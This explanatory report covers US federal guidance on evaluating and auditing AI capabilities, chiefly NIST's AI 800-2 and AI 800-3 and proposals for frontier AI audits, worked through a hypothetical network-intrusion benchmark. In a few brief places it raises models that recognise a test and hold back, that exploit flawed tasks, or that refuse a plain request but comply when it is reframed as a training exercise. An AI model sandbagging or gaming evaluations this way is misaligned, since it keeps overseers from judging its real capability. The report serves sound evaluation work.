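# Evaluating and Auditing AI Capabilities: What a Government Standard Would Need to Measure

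## The federal documents and the basic terms

An evaluation of an AI system is a planned test of what the system does, with a procedure, a scoring rule and a result. In an audit, an independent examiner compares such results with a stated requirement and reports a conclusion. Developers of large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and produce text in reply, have run evaluations for years, mostly by methods they chose themselves. Governments are interested because some of the abilities being tested, such as finding security holes in software or giving advice on dangerous viruses, could do serious harm. Regulators and buyers also have trouble comparing results when each company designs its own test. The US federal government began trying to write down common methods in October 2023. That work continues in a series of documents from the National Institute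 of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce that develops methods of measurement and has no general power to regulate.

### The task of 2023 and its fate

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it without a vote in Congress. Section 4.1(a)(i)(C) required NIST to launch an initiative to create "guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities". NIST explained that the task concerned capabilities that could cause harm, and gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. The clause covers advice on method and actual test material, and it covers both producing results and judging them. It contains no pass mark and no rule on who should do the auditing.

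Under neighbouring clauses, NIST also had to write guidelines for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to help provide testing environments. NIST reported on all of this work together, so it is hard to tell which product was meant to fulfil which clause. On 29 April 2024 NIST announced GenAI, a series of challenges for generative AI. On 28 May it launched ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme that assesses AI systems' effects on people in realistic use as well as their accuracy. On 26 July it released Dioptra, free software for measuring how far certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. The same day it published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, numbered AI 800-1. A foundation model is a large general-purpose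 model on which others can build, and "dual-use" means that it can be used for harmful purposes as well as legitimate ones. The draft's examples of misuse include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and with cyber attacks.

Auditing got little attention in this first round. The heading of NIST's progress page includes the word, but the text below is only about evaluation, and none of the four products is a manual for auditors.

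NIST released a second draft of AI 800-1 in January 2025, and its *Guidelines* (2024), a web page updated that month, invited comments until 15 March. President Donald Trump revoked the order that same month, before the comment period ended. His December order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described his predecessor's policy as an attempt to paralyse the industry. The revocation ended the instruction to NIST, but the drafts remained and the agency continued to work on evaluation.

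### The AI Action Plan and the centre's three names

NIST's present mandate comes largely from America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) counted more than 90 recommended actions in the plan, more than 25 of which name the agency. Several resemble the 2023 task: supporting the science of measuring and evaluating AI models, building and maintaining evaluations that bear on national security, and publishing guidelines for federal agencies to conduct their own evaluations of AI systems. Others reflect the new administration's priorities, such as testing Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. No item in NIST's list mentions auditing. NIST files AI 800-2, its draft on benchmark testing, under the item about federal agencies' own evaluations. The draft's formal basis is therefore the 2025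 plan, though its subject overlaps with the evaluation half of the 2023 task.

The unit that does most of this work has changed its name twice. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). According to NIST, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Documents from all three periods remain in use, and "US AISI", "CAISI" and "CAISSI" all refer to the same organisation.

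The centre's duties have changed less than its name. Its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has a list of duties that opens almost word for word like the one SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy, reproduced after the first renaming. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the page names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The emphasis on cyber and biological harm therefore remains, although the order that introduced it is no longer in force.

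The words "Super Intelligence" in the latest name come from an executive order that Trump signed in late September 2026. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) gives the order's title as "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The executive branch must now use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", as far as the law permits. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, so the new term is easy to misread. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order gives SI the meaning that federal law already gives to AI, and asks officials to develop a possible new definition within 60 days. An "SI system" in a NIST draft of November 2026 is therefore what NIST would have called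 an AI system in August, though a new definition with a different scope could change that.

### The documents and their status

NIST usually publishes guidance first as an "initial public draft", collects comments, revises the text and may issue further drafts before a final version. Six documents bear most directly on the evaluation of capabilities:

| Document | Date | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
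| AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* | July 2024; second draft January 2025 | Second public draft; comments closed 15 March 2025 | How developers can manage the risk of deliberate misuse |
| AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* | 30 January 2026 | Initial public draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 | How to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests |
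| AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* | 17 February 2026 | Finished publication | Statistical analysis of benchmark results |
| AI 800-4 | Early 2026 | Finished publication | Monitoring of AI systems after release |
| AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | August 2026 | Initial public draft | Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of AI systems |
| SP 2400-801, on SI-driven uplift | 24 November 2026 | Initial public draft; comments open until 22 February 2027 | How to measure the difference an AI system makes to what people can achieve |

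No final version of any of the four drafts has been found. NIST's list of current drafts, updated on 2 March 2026, still included the second draft of AI 800-1, but this is weak evidence that the draft is still current, because the list also includes drafts from as far back as 2019 and omits AI 800-2 from its 2026 entries. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, linked to the January draft of AI 800-2 in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which would be odd if a final text had been available. The other two drafts are more recent. NIST (2026) posted its request for comments on AI 200-2 on 4 August, and the comment period announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) runs into 2027.

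The two finished publications are the least like rulebooks. AI 800-3 is a study of statistical method. AI 800-4 organises findings from practitioner workshops and a literature review to identify current practices and difficulties in monitoring. NIST's practical advice on conducting capability evaluations is still in draft.

### Model, agent, harness, benchmark, evaluation

An invented example shows how the terms these documents use differ. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a language model can find security flaws in software. Its staff collect 50 short programs, each with one planted flaw, and give the model a point each time it identifies the faulty line. Together, the 50 programs and the scoring rule are a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that the laboratory can give to different systems.

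The model is the trained network, which takes in text and returns text. In a first run, the staff paste each program into the model and record its answer, and the model finds 20 of the 50 flaws. In a second run, they connect the same model to software that lets it execute the programs, read the error messages, keep notes and try again, and it finds 35. This software is called the harness. A model that uses a harness to take a series of steps towards a goal is an agent. Companies also sell agents for ordinary work, and NIST describes them as systems that can automate complex tasks for their users.

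An evaluation is the whole planned test: the benchmark, the version of the model, the harness, the number of attempts per program, the scoring method and the result. The laboratory has therefore run two evaluations with one benchmark. The score rose from 40 to 70 per cent, although the model and the programs stayed the same. Reporting only that "the model scores 70 per cent on flaw-finding" leaves out the part of the set-up that produced 30 of those 70 points.

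In the example, a short script can do the grading because each answer is a line number. Such an evaluation is automated and takes little effort to repeat on a new model. If the laboratory had asked for written explanations of each flaw, the staff would have had to read them or have a second language model grade them. The International Network describes grading by language model as common in automated evaluations. A language model can grade far more answers than human readers could, but it can also grade them wrongly, which adds a new source of error.

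### How AI 800-2 divides the work

AI 800-2 is the federal document closest to a handbook for tests of this kind. CAISI announced it in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, writing that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The draft has a glossary and three sections that follow the steps of an evaluation: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

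The first stage comes before anyone runs a model. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI wants evaluators to write down which capability they mean to measure and how the result will be used. They should then record what each benchmark measures, and whether it matches the objective or serves as a proxy. The laboratory's 50 programs are a proxy. A planted flaw in a short program somewhat resembles a flaw in a power station's control software, but finding the first does not prove that the model could find the second.

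In the second stage, the evaluators fix the protocol, the procedure for the test, and carry it out. Smith lists several of CAISI's concerns about this stage. Results should be comparable across models, and test conditions should somewhat resemble real use. Evaluators need to control cost, because a model that uses more computation for reasoning may score higher. They also need safeguards against cheating, such as looking up the answers online. The decision whether to allow internet access is especially important, because if the laboratory copied its programs from a public website, a model with a browser could find the flaws without analysing the code.

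The third stage covers analysis and reporting. CAISI recommends that evaluators state a score's uncertainty, with a standard error or confidence interval, and limit their claims to what the benchmark supports. For example, a score of 35 out of 50 has a standard error, by the simplest formula, of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points, which gives a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of 57 to 83 per cent. An evaluator following this advice would report that interval and write that the model, with tools, found 35 of 50 planted flaws in short programs, rather than make the much broader claim that it can find security flaws.

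AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), covers this last stage in more detail. It applies a family of regression models to the results of 22 language models on three well-known benchmarks. According to *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026), the analysis separates performance on the exact questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two figures can differ, and evaluators have to calculate them differently. In the laboratory's case, the first figure describes performance on its 50 programs, and the second describes performance on short programs with flaws in general.

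CAISI wrote AI 800-2 mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, whether as developers, deployers or third-party testers. It also had the readers of evaluation reports in mind, and it invited business decision-makers, procurement specialists and engineers who build AI into other products to comment. It asked them which practices are already established and which are still emerging.

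The draft's scope is deliberately narrow. Automated benchmarks suit tasks that are structured, stable over time and checkable. They suit subjective or changing tasks less well, and they are weak when a person takes part in the work. That last limit matters a great deal for the harms Biden singled out in 2023. Whether a model helps someone with little training carry out a dangerous biological procedure depends on what the person manages to do, so questioning the model alone cannot settle it. CAISI said in January 2026 that it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation, and SP 2400-801 covers this type, which measures uplift.

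### Guidance, standard and regulation

All six documents are guidance, meaning advice that an organisation may follow, adapt or ignore. NIST says AI 800-2 is meant for voluntary adoption, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also describes the draft's practices as voluntary.

A technical standard is more formal. Experts from companies, universities and governments agree on its text within a standards organisation, and its requirements are normally precise enough to check whether a product or procedure meets them. In the United States, private bodies lead this process. NIST contributes "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with outside groups and gives to standards organisations as a starting point. By March 2026 it had released outlines for two of them, one on testing, evaluation, verification and validation and the other on the documentation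 of datasets and models. A task group in NIST's AI consortium, an association of more than 280 organisations, works on the testing draft, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. Outsiders have had little information about the consortium's progress. NIST had not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

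A regulation is a binding rule that a public authority makes under a law and can enforce. None of the six documents is a regulation, and the administration has shown no wish to turn them into regulations. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

The categories can still overlap. NIST wrote SP 800-53, its catalogue of computer security controls, as guidance, but contractors must now apply it under federal purchasing rules and under FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* cites that history as a reason for companies to take even a voluntary NIST draft seriously. The same could happen with AI 800-2 if federal buyers began to ask for evaluations that follow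 it. Their contracts would make the practices binding on sellers, though the document itself would remain guidance.

None of these documents is yet a standard for auditing AI capabilities. AI 800-2 comes closest, but its three stages end with a report of results. An auditor would also need a requirement that the results must meet, rules on how much evidence is enough, and a set form for stating the conclusion. Demand for such a standard has grown. The heads of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Indian Defense News reports that they agreed to commission independent external assessments and to set up board committees that receive the audit reports. The accord is voluntary, and the assessors the companies hire will have no NIST audit standard to apply.

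## How an audit differs from an evaluation

An assessor hired under the accord would normally start from a claim the developer has already made about its model. In a hypothetical case, a developer gives its new language model 200 tasks that each require breaking into a simulated computer network. The model solves 34 of them, or 17 per cent. The developer has promised further safeguards if the model reaches a capability threshold of 20 per cent, and it announces that the model is below the threshold.

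So far the developer has done an evaluation, and nobody has done an audit. In an audit, an independent examiner would take the announcement, work out what would make it true, gather evidence and report a conclusion. The examiner might rerun some of the 200 tasks, which would be an evaluation within the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the words in a similar way. In that paper, "evaluation" means measuring or analysing an AI system or the organisation behind it, and "verification" means confirming that a specific claim is true. The audits it proposes for leading developers combine the two and draw on non-public information.

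### The parts of an audit

The developer's announcement claims that the model solved 34 of 200 tasks and that it is below the threshold. An auditor could settle the first claim with complete records of the test. The second concerns what the model can do, including for users who write better prompts or connect better tools than the developer's staff did. The auditor has to establish which claim the developer wants examined, because readers could easily mistake a confirmed count for a confirmed capability level.

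The stated requirement, or criterion, is the 20 per cent threshold, and its exact wording matters. If the policy refers to the model's score on these 200 tasks under the developer's own set-up, an accurate count is enough. If it refers to the share of all such intrusion problems the model could solve at its best, the 200 tasks are only a sample, and the developer's set-up is one of many possible.

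To verify a reported score, an auditor would need the log of every attempt, the scoring script, a record of the model version tested, and any runs the developer discarded. To judge the model's capability level, the auditor would also need to try to get a higher score, because a capable model could score low if the developer made only a half-hearted attempt.

The examiner must be independent of the developer and know enough about network intrusion to recognise a badly built task. The examiner then reports to outsiders whether the evidence supports the claim, and with what confidence. A consultant who privately tells the developer that its test is weak may help the developer, but gives buyers and regulators nothing they can rely on.

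### Three older traditions

Auditors in other fields assemble these parts in different ways:

| | Financial attestation | Government performance audit | Conformity assessment of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A company's statement about its own accounts | Often none; the auditor chooses a question about a programme | A maker's statement that a product meets a standard |
| Criterion | Accounting rules | Laws, programme goals or recognised good practice | A technical requirement, often a number with a unit |
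| Main evidence | Records, samples of transactions, tests of internal controls | Documents, interviews, data on results | Laboratory tests, sometimes factory inspections |
| Conclusion | An opinion on the statement | Findings and recommendations | Pass or fail, often with a certificate |

In financial attestation, the company writes the accounts and the accountant examines them. Neither writes the accounting rules; for US companies, a separate standards board does. An audit of annual accounts gives "reasonable assurance", which is high but short of certainty. A lighter review gives "limited assurance", and the accountant typically reports only that they found nothing to contradict the accounts.

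Brundage and colleagues find much to copy in financial auditing. Accountants routinely read highly sensitive records, check a company's internal controls as well as individual figures, and distinguish error from fraud. Financial auditing also offers warnings. Enron and Wirecard collapsed after auditors had approved their accounts. There is also a lasting "expectations gap", in which the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less. A developer that advertised its model as "audited" after an examiner had confirmed the count of 34 would create a similar gap.

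A government performance auditor can start without a claim from management, for example by asking whether an agency's programme achieves its purpose. The auditor then reports where the facts fall short of the criterion, why, and with what effect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies on behalf of Congress, extended this approach to AI in June 2021 in *Artificial Intelligence: An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities*. The framework has four principles, on governance, data, performance and monitoring, with key practices, questions and audit procedures for each. Under the performance principle, an auditor checks whether the agency has defined suitable metrics and assessed the system against them. The agency still has to decide what score is good enough. That is manageable for a system with one stated purpose, such as sorting benefit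 claims. A general-purpose model has no single purpose from which to derive a metric, and a capability such as breaking into networks is one its developer doesn't want the public to use.

Conformity assessment looks like the closest match, because it compares a number with a limit. A laboratory might measure the current that leaks from an electric kettle and compare it with the maximum in a safety standard. The unit is fixed and other laboratories can repeat the measurement. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory that declares a product compliant to document how it accounted for measurement uncertainty. The next kettle off the production line is also nearly identical to the tested one.

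Counts of tasks solved are comparable only when everyone uses the same tasks. A developer can also change a model's instructions or tools in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the system changes materially, but they concede there is no consensus on how large a change should count.

### Process, safeguards and capability

An auditor can examine a developer's procedures, the safeguards around its model, or the model's capability. A good result for one of these is weak evidence about the others.

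A process audit examines what the organisation did. In the invented case, the auditor would check whether the staff finalised the scoring rule before the run, whether they reported every run, and whether the people who approved the release followed company policy. Most of the evidence would be interviews and dated documents.

Safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model's abilities. They include training that makes the model refuse harmful requests and filters that block certain requests and answers. Auditing safeguards means attacking them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply strong adversarial pressure, as in penetration testing, where hired specialists attack a client's computer systems to find weaknesses that no checklist anticipated. The guidance on automated evaluations from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves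 adversarial probing of safeguards out of scope, so it offers auditors little help with this.

A capability audit measures what the model can do without those barriers, and confusing it with a safeguard audit can reverse the result. Suppose the developer ran its 200 tasks on the public version of the model, which refused 60 of them. The score of 17 per cent would then reflect both ability and refusals. On the 140 tasks the model attempted, its success rate would be 24 per cent, which is above the threshold. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to test versions without safety guardrails when they need an upper bound on the risk.

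They also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the object examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, a developer may control its public model well while its own staff use an internal model with wider permissions. They therefore prefer audits of whole companies. By contrast, the outside assessors in their survey of practice up to December 2025 mostly tested capabilities and, increasingly, behavioural tendencies such as deception, and paid comparatively little attention to governance or safety culture.

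### Why procedures are easier to attest than capability levels

That concentration on capability is awkward, because there is a good argument that a capability level is the hardest thing for an auditor to vouch for:

1. An audit opinion needs a criterion.
2. A criterion about capability needs a measured quantity with a known error.
3. Present evaluations seldom supply such a quantity.
4. Auditors can therefore attest to procedures more firmly than to capability levels.

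An audit needs a criterion because without one the auditor has nothing to compare the evidence with. Work without a criterion can still be valuable. Penetration testers produce it regularly, and accountants sometimes carry out procedures a client has specified and report the findings without an opinion. An AI assessor could likewise report that three weeks of effort raised the count from 34 to 51 tasks, and leave the judgement to the reader.

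An auditor does not always need to know the error in a measurement. If the model had solved none of the 200 tasks, or 190 of them, a crude measurement would be enough. One genuine success is also enough to show that a model can carry out a particular intrusion. Financial auditors accept estimates, such as how many loans a bank's customers will fail to repay, because accounting rules govern how companies make and disclose them. But in the invented case, the developer claims that an ability stays below a threshold, and the result is close to it. Six more solved tasks would have put the model on the threshold, and the usual margin of error for 200 tasks is larger than that. The auditor therefore cannot reach a verdict on the capability without knowing how large the error might be and in which direction it runs.

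The developer could try to avoid this difficulty by defining its threshold as a score on its own test, so that the auditor would only have to check the score. The criterion would then lose most of its meaning, because the developer could satisfy it by making the tasks harder or the set-up weaker. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law here, the principle that once a metric becomes a target, people work towards it and lose sight of the outcome it was meant to measure.

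In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked what information came with them. In 96.5 per cent of cases, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length, was missing. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second measurement to compare. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of those cases.

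These figures describe public records. A developer may have the missing settings on file, where an auditor with access could read them, so part of the problem is poor reporting and could be fixed quickly. Statisticians can also estimate part of the missing error. NIST reports that the regression models in AI 800-3 often quantify uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Those regression models cannot correct for a tester who gave the AI poor tools, or for tasks that have little to do with real networks. Some of the methods are also still unsettled. In its outline for a standard on AI testing, NIST asks reviewers to point out any content that is "not ready for standardization".

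Process auditors also need criteria. According to Brundage and colleagues, no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria exists for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Existing regulations mostly require a developer to have some safety policy and set few substantive standards for it. An auditor will therefore often have to use the developer's own policy as the criterion, and the developer can write a policy that is easy to meet. A process audit rests on firmer evidence than a capability audit, but it may only confirm that the developer met an undemanding requirement.

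The four sample conclusions that Brundage and colleagues wrote for audits of increasing depth fit this narrower version of the argument, and none of them puts a figure on what a model can do. After a three-week audit, the assessors might report that they "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". After a longer one, they might confirm that they reproduced the company's internal evaluations and that the company followed its own release rules. The samples for the two most demanding audits concern undisclosed training runs and compliance with agreed restrictions.

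Audits need not wait for better measures of capability. A process audit can uncover a discarded run, a favourable selection of results or a difference between the tested model and the released one, and any of these could invalidate the developer's claim. Measurement also tends to improve when people have to rely on it. If two auditors examined the same 200 tasks and reached different verdicts, they would have a reason to find out why. Brundage and colleagues want independent monitors to track how often auditors agree on the same evidence, but assessors now usually work under confidential contracts, so many disagreements may never become public. Other industries often adopted stricter checks only after serious harm. Brundage and colleagues note that approval of medicines before sale became mandatory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed more than 100 people.

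### A standard workflow

Brundage and colleagues want companies, auditors, regulators and standards bodies to develop the missing criteria. These would draw on regulation, international standards, industry practice and companies' own commitments, and experts would write further criteria for new risks. They also propose a standard process: scoping, access, evidence gathering, analysis, verification, continuous monitoring and reporting.

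In the invented case, the contract would name the claim, the model version and the threshold. Before any new test, the auditor would register the questions, the metrics and the definition of success, so that nobody could change them after seeing the results. The auditor would then obtain the logs and a version of the model without refusals, rescore the 34 successes, check a sample of the 166 failures, and try to raise the score. At fixed points, the developer could correct factual errors and respond to the draft conclusions. The auditor would keep those responses on record, and an arbitrator could settle remaining disputes. After publication, the auditor would check that the model on sale was still the one the report described.

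Brundage and colleagues want predefined criteria that make companies comparable, but they also want auditors to choose their own metrics and decide what counts as success. Financial auditors have no such freedom over accounting rules. If one auditor counts a task as solved when the model reaches the target machine, and another requires it to copy a file from that machine, their success rates are not comparable. Registering the definition of success in advance prevents an auditor from changing it during an audit, but two auditors can still register different definitions.

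Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in auditing becoming more common. They also have rare experience of the work. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of a report by the developer Anthropic, on the risk of sabotage by its models, as one of the first assessments to reach even the lowest of their audit levels.

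*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. A hospital could use it to find out whether a system suits its wards. But two organisations that follow the method can end up with quite different tests, so the method alone cannot give auditors a shared criterion.

### What a report should disclose

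Practice 3.2 of AI 800-2, on sharing evaluation details and data, includes the advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", as quoted in Princeton University's comment. In the invented case, the result for each task would show whether the 34 successes were all on easy tasks or included some of the hardest, which the 17 per cent figure does not show.

The draft also lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test, as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers go further and argue that transcripts are essential for judging safety and compliance. In simulated customer-service conversations, they found from transcripts that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation among all the models they tested, which they could not have learned from final scores alone. Transcripts of intrusion attempts could show that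 a model failed because the harness crashed, or that it stopped one command short of success. These transcripts could also contain working attack methods, so an auditor may have to read them in confidence and publish only a description.

Under Practice 3.3, evaluators should qualify their claims. The Princeton researchers suggest adding a warning that a single run can substantially overestimate or underestimate an agent's performance and should not be treated as proof of a reliable capability.

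An audit report has to cover the auditor's own work as well as the test. Brundage and colleagues want it to state the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of assurance, the conclusions and reservations, the reasoning, and recommendations for fixing any problems. Under the reporting template in *Audit Cards* (2025), auditors would also explain how they connect test scores to the goal of the evaluation, who selected and paid them, how much time and computing power they had, and when their results will become obsolete. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's federal department for innovation and industry (ISED), sets out general principles for developers, government agencies and independent evaluators, whose disclosure norms now differ with their roles and interests.

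Full disclosure to everyone is rarely possible. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the complete report. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

Under these rules, the auditor in the invented case could not simply write that the model is below the threshold for network intrusion. If the records supported this, the auditor could confirm that the tested version solved 34 of the 200 tasks under the developer's protocol, and that the developer had fixed this protocol in advance and reported every run. The auditor would also state that they give no opinion on the model's performance with other tools or on other kinds of network. These findings are much narrower than the developer's claim and leave open whether the model's capability is below the threshold.

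### The questions for the auditor

To reach a firmer conclusion, the auditor would need answers to the following questions:

1. Which ability do the 200 tasks measure, and how closely do they resemble intrusions into real networks?
2. Which tools, instructions, computing budget and number of attempts did the model have, and how far would the score rise with better ones?
3. Had the model met any of the tasks in training, did it exploit flaws in them, or did it recognise the test and hold back?
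4. How far might the result move from 17 per cent if the developer repeated the test or used 200 other tasks of the same kind?
5. Why is the threshold 20 per cent, and what could an attacker do with a model that reached it?
6. Which records, staff and versions of the model may the auditor examine, and who chooses and pays the auditor?
7. Which federal documents could the auditor use, and what may a buyer, a regulator or a court infer from the conclusion?
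8. Which parts of the developer's claim could an audit standard cover today, and which would have to remain open?

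## Defining the capability to be measured

The auditor in the invented case can count the 34 solved tasks in the test records but has to infer the model's capability for network intrusion from them, much as a teacher infers a pupil's command of French from an exam. This capability is what psychologists call a construct, a property that researchers cannot observe directly and have to estimate from behaviour they can observe. Personality is another example.

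*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides the inference into four parts: a phenomenon, a task that stands for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about what the score means. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key. In the invented case, the phenomenon is intrusion ability, the task is to break into simulated networks, the metric is the share of tasks solved, and the claim is that the model is below the threshold.

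### Ability, average, inclination and impact

A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, which is different from how well it does on average. Suppose the model breaks into one of the networks once in 20 attempts. Its average on that task is 5 per cent, but the one success shows that it can do the task. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeated trials showed that the highest scores came from outputs the models were unlikely to produce. The models could do the tasks, but would usually fail on a single attempt. A rare success is enough for an attacker who can try 20 times unnoticed, but of little use to one whose first failure sets off an alarm. A statement about capability therefore has to include the number of attempts.

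Inclination, which evaluators call propensity, is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Refusals make inclination hard to separate from ability. A model might refuse to break into a company's network when the user asks plainly but do it when the user calls it a training exercise, even though its ability is the same in both cases. A model that refused every wording the testers tried would score zero, as would a model without the ability, which is another reason to test versions without safeguards.

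In the report on its ARIA pilot, NIST (2025) defines impact as a real-world failure or opportunity that results from risks. A model that solved all 200 tasks might do no damage if its users were all security staff testing their own networks. Another model might fail every task and still help criminals by writing emails that trick employees into revealing their passwords, an ability the tasks don't measure. Researchers need a separate kind of study to measure uplift, which is how much more people achieve with a model's help.

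The ARIA report also defines "capability" itself, as the "expected functionality" of the applications that companies submit for testing. This definition works for a meal planner, which is expected to plan meals. But it would exclude the abilities that Biden's order singled out, such as breaking into networks, because those are not expected functions of a general chatbot. An auditor who uses one federal document's definition with another should check that the word means the same thing in both.

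### Practices 1.1 and 1.2

AI 800-2 advises writing down what a test should measure and how the results will be used (Practice 1.1). Practice 1.2 covers choosing benchmarks that fit this objective.

The intended use determines which figure the evaluator needs. A company choosing a model to answer customers' questions will mostly care about typical performance. A developer deciding whether its model is dangerous needs to know the best performance an attacker could get from it. CAISI treats measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice under 1.1. Princeton University's comment quotes CAISI as noting that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best or worst cases.

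More detailed advice on the construct comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on AI 800-2. Evaluators should give a precise definition that they can put into practice, state what it leaves out, and measure any components separately. In the invented case, a suitable statement might read:

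> The test measures whether the model, working alone with a command line, can take control of a named machine in a simulated network of up to 20 machines within four hours. It does not cover deceiving employees, gaining physical access or avoiding detection. The developer will use the result to decide whether the model needs further safeguards.

An auditor could check any of the 200 tasks against this description. That would be impossible if the developer had written only that the test measures "cyber capability".

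Under Practice 1.2, evaluators choose between direct measures and proxies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes benchmarks that measure the construct itself, those that are conceptually related to it, and those that predict a later outcome. Evaluators using a direct measure should check that the questions cover the relevant range of tasks and have a realistic format. Those using a conceptually related benchmark need evidence of the connection, such as expert knowledge or a threat model (a description of who might attack and how). The 200 tasks directly measure the ability to break into simulated networks but are a proxy for breaking into real ones, so the developer needs evidence of the connection before it can make any claim about real networks.

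The guide also recommends inspecting questions by hand and checking that they are suitably difficult. If nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails, the benchmark cannot distinguish between them. A human baseline helps readers interpret the score. A model that scored 17 per cent would be close to the level of professional intruders if they solved 20 per cent of the tasks in the same time, but far below it if they solved 95 per cent.

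The network warns that automation may lead evaluators to choose constructs that software can score easily. A script can check whether the model copied a file from the target machine, but it can't easily determine whether a skilled defender would have noticed the intrusion. A developer might therefore leave stealth out of the test, although it matters a great deal in a real attack. When evaluators automate scoring, the network wants them to compare the scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

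### How benchmarks miss their target

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues examined how well published benchmarks support such claims. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model reduced them further to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read those articles, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered the same 21 questions about each.

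| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| A contested definition, among those that gave one | 47.8% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Only artificially constructed tasks | 28.5% |
| Random sampling of tasks, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
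| Evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |

Nearly every article had a weakness in at least one area. The percentages are approximate because reviewers had to use judgement. On 46 articles that two people reviewed, their agreement score averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and developers' tests for dangerous capabilities are often of that kind.

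Benchmarks often define their target too vaguely. Most of the articles (61.2 per cent) defined their phenomenon as a broad ability made up of several narrower ones. "Agentic capabilities", for example, can include recognising what the user wants and producing output in a fixed format. A model that gets the format wrong may fail a task it otherwise understands. Bean and colleagues suggest testing such secondary skills separately and allowing retries.

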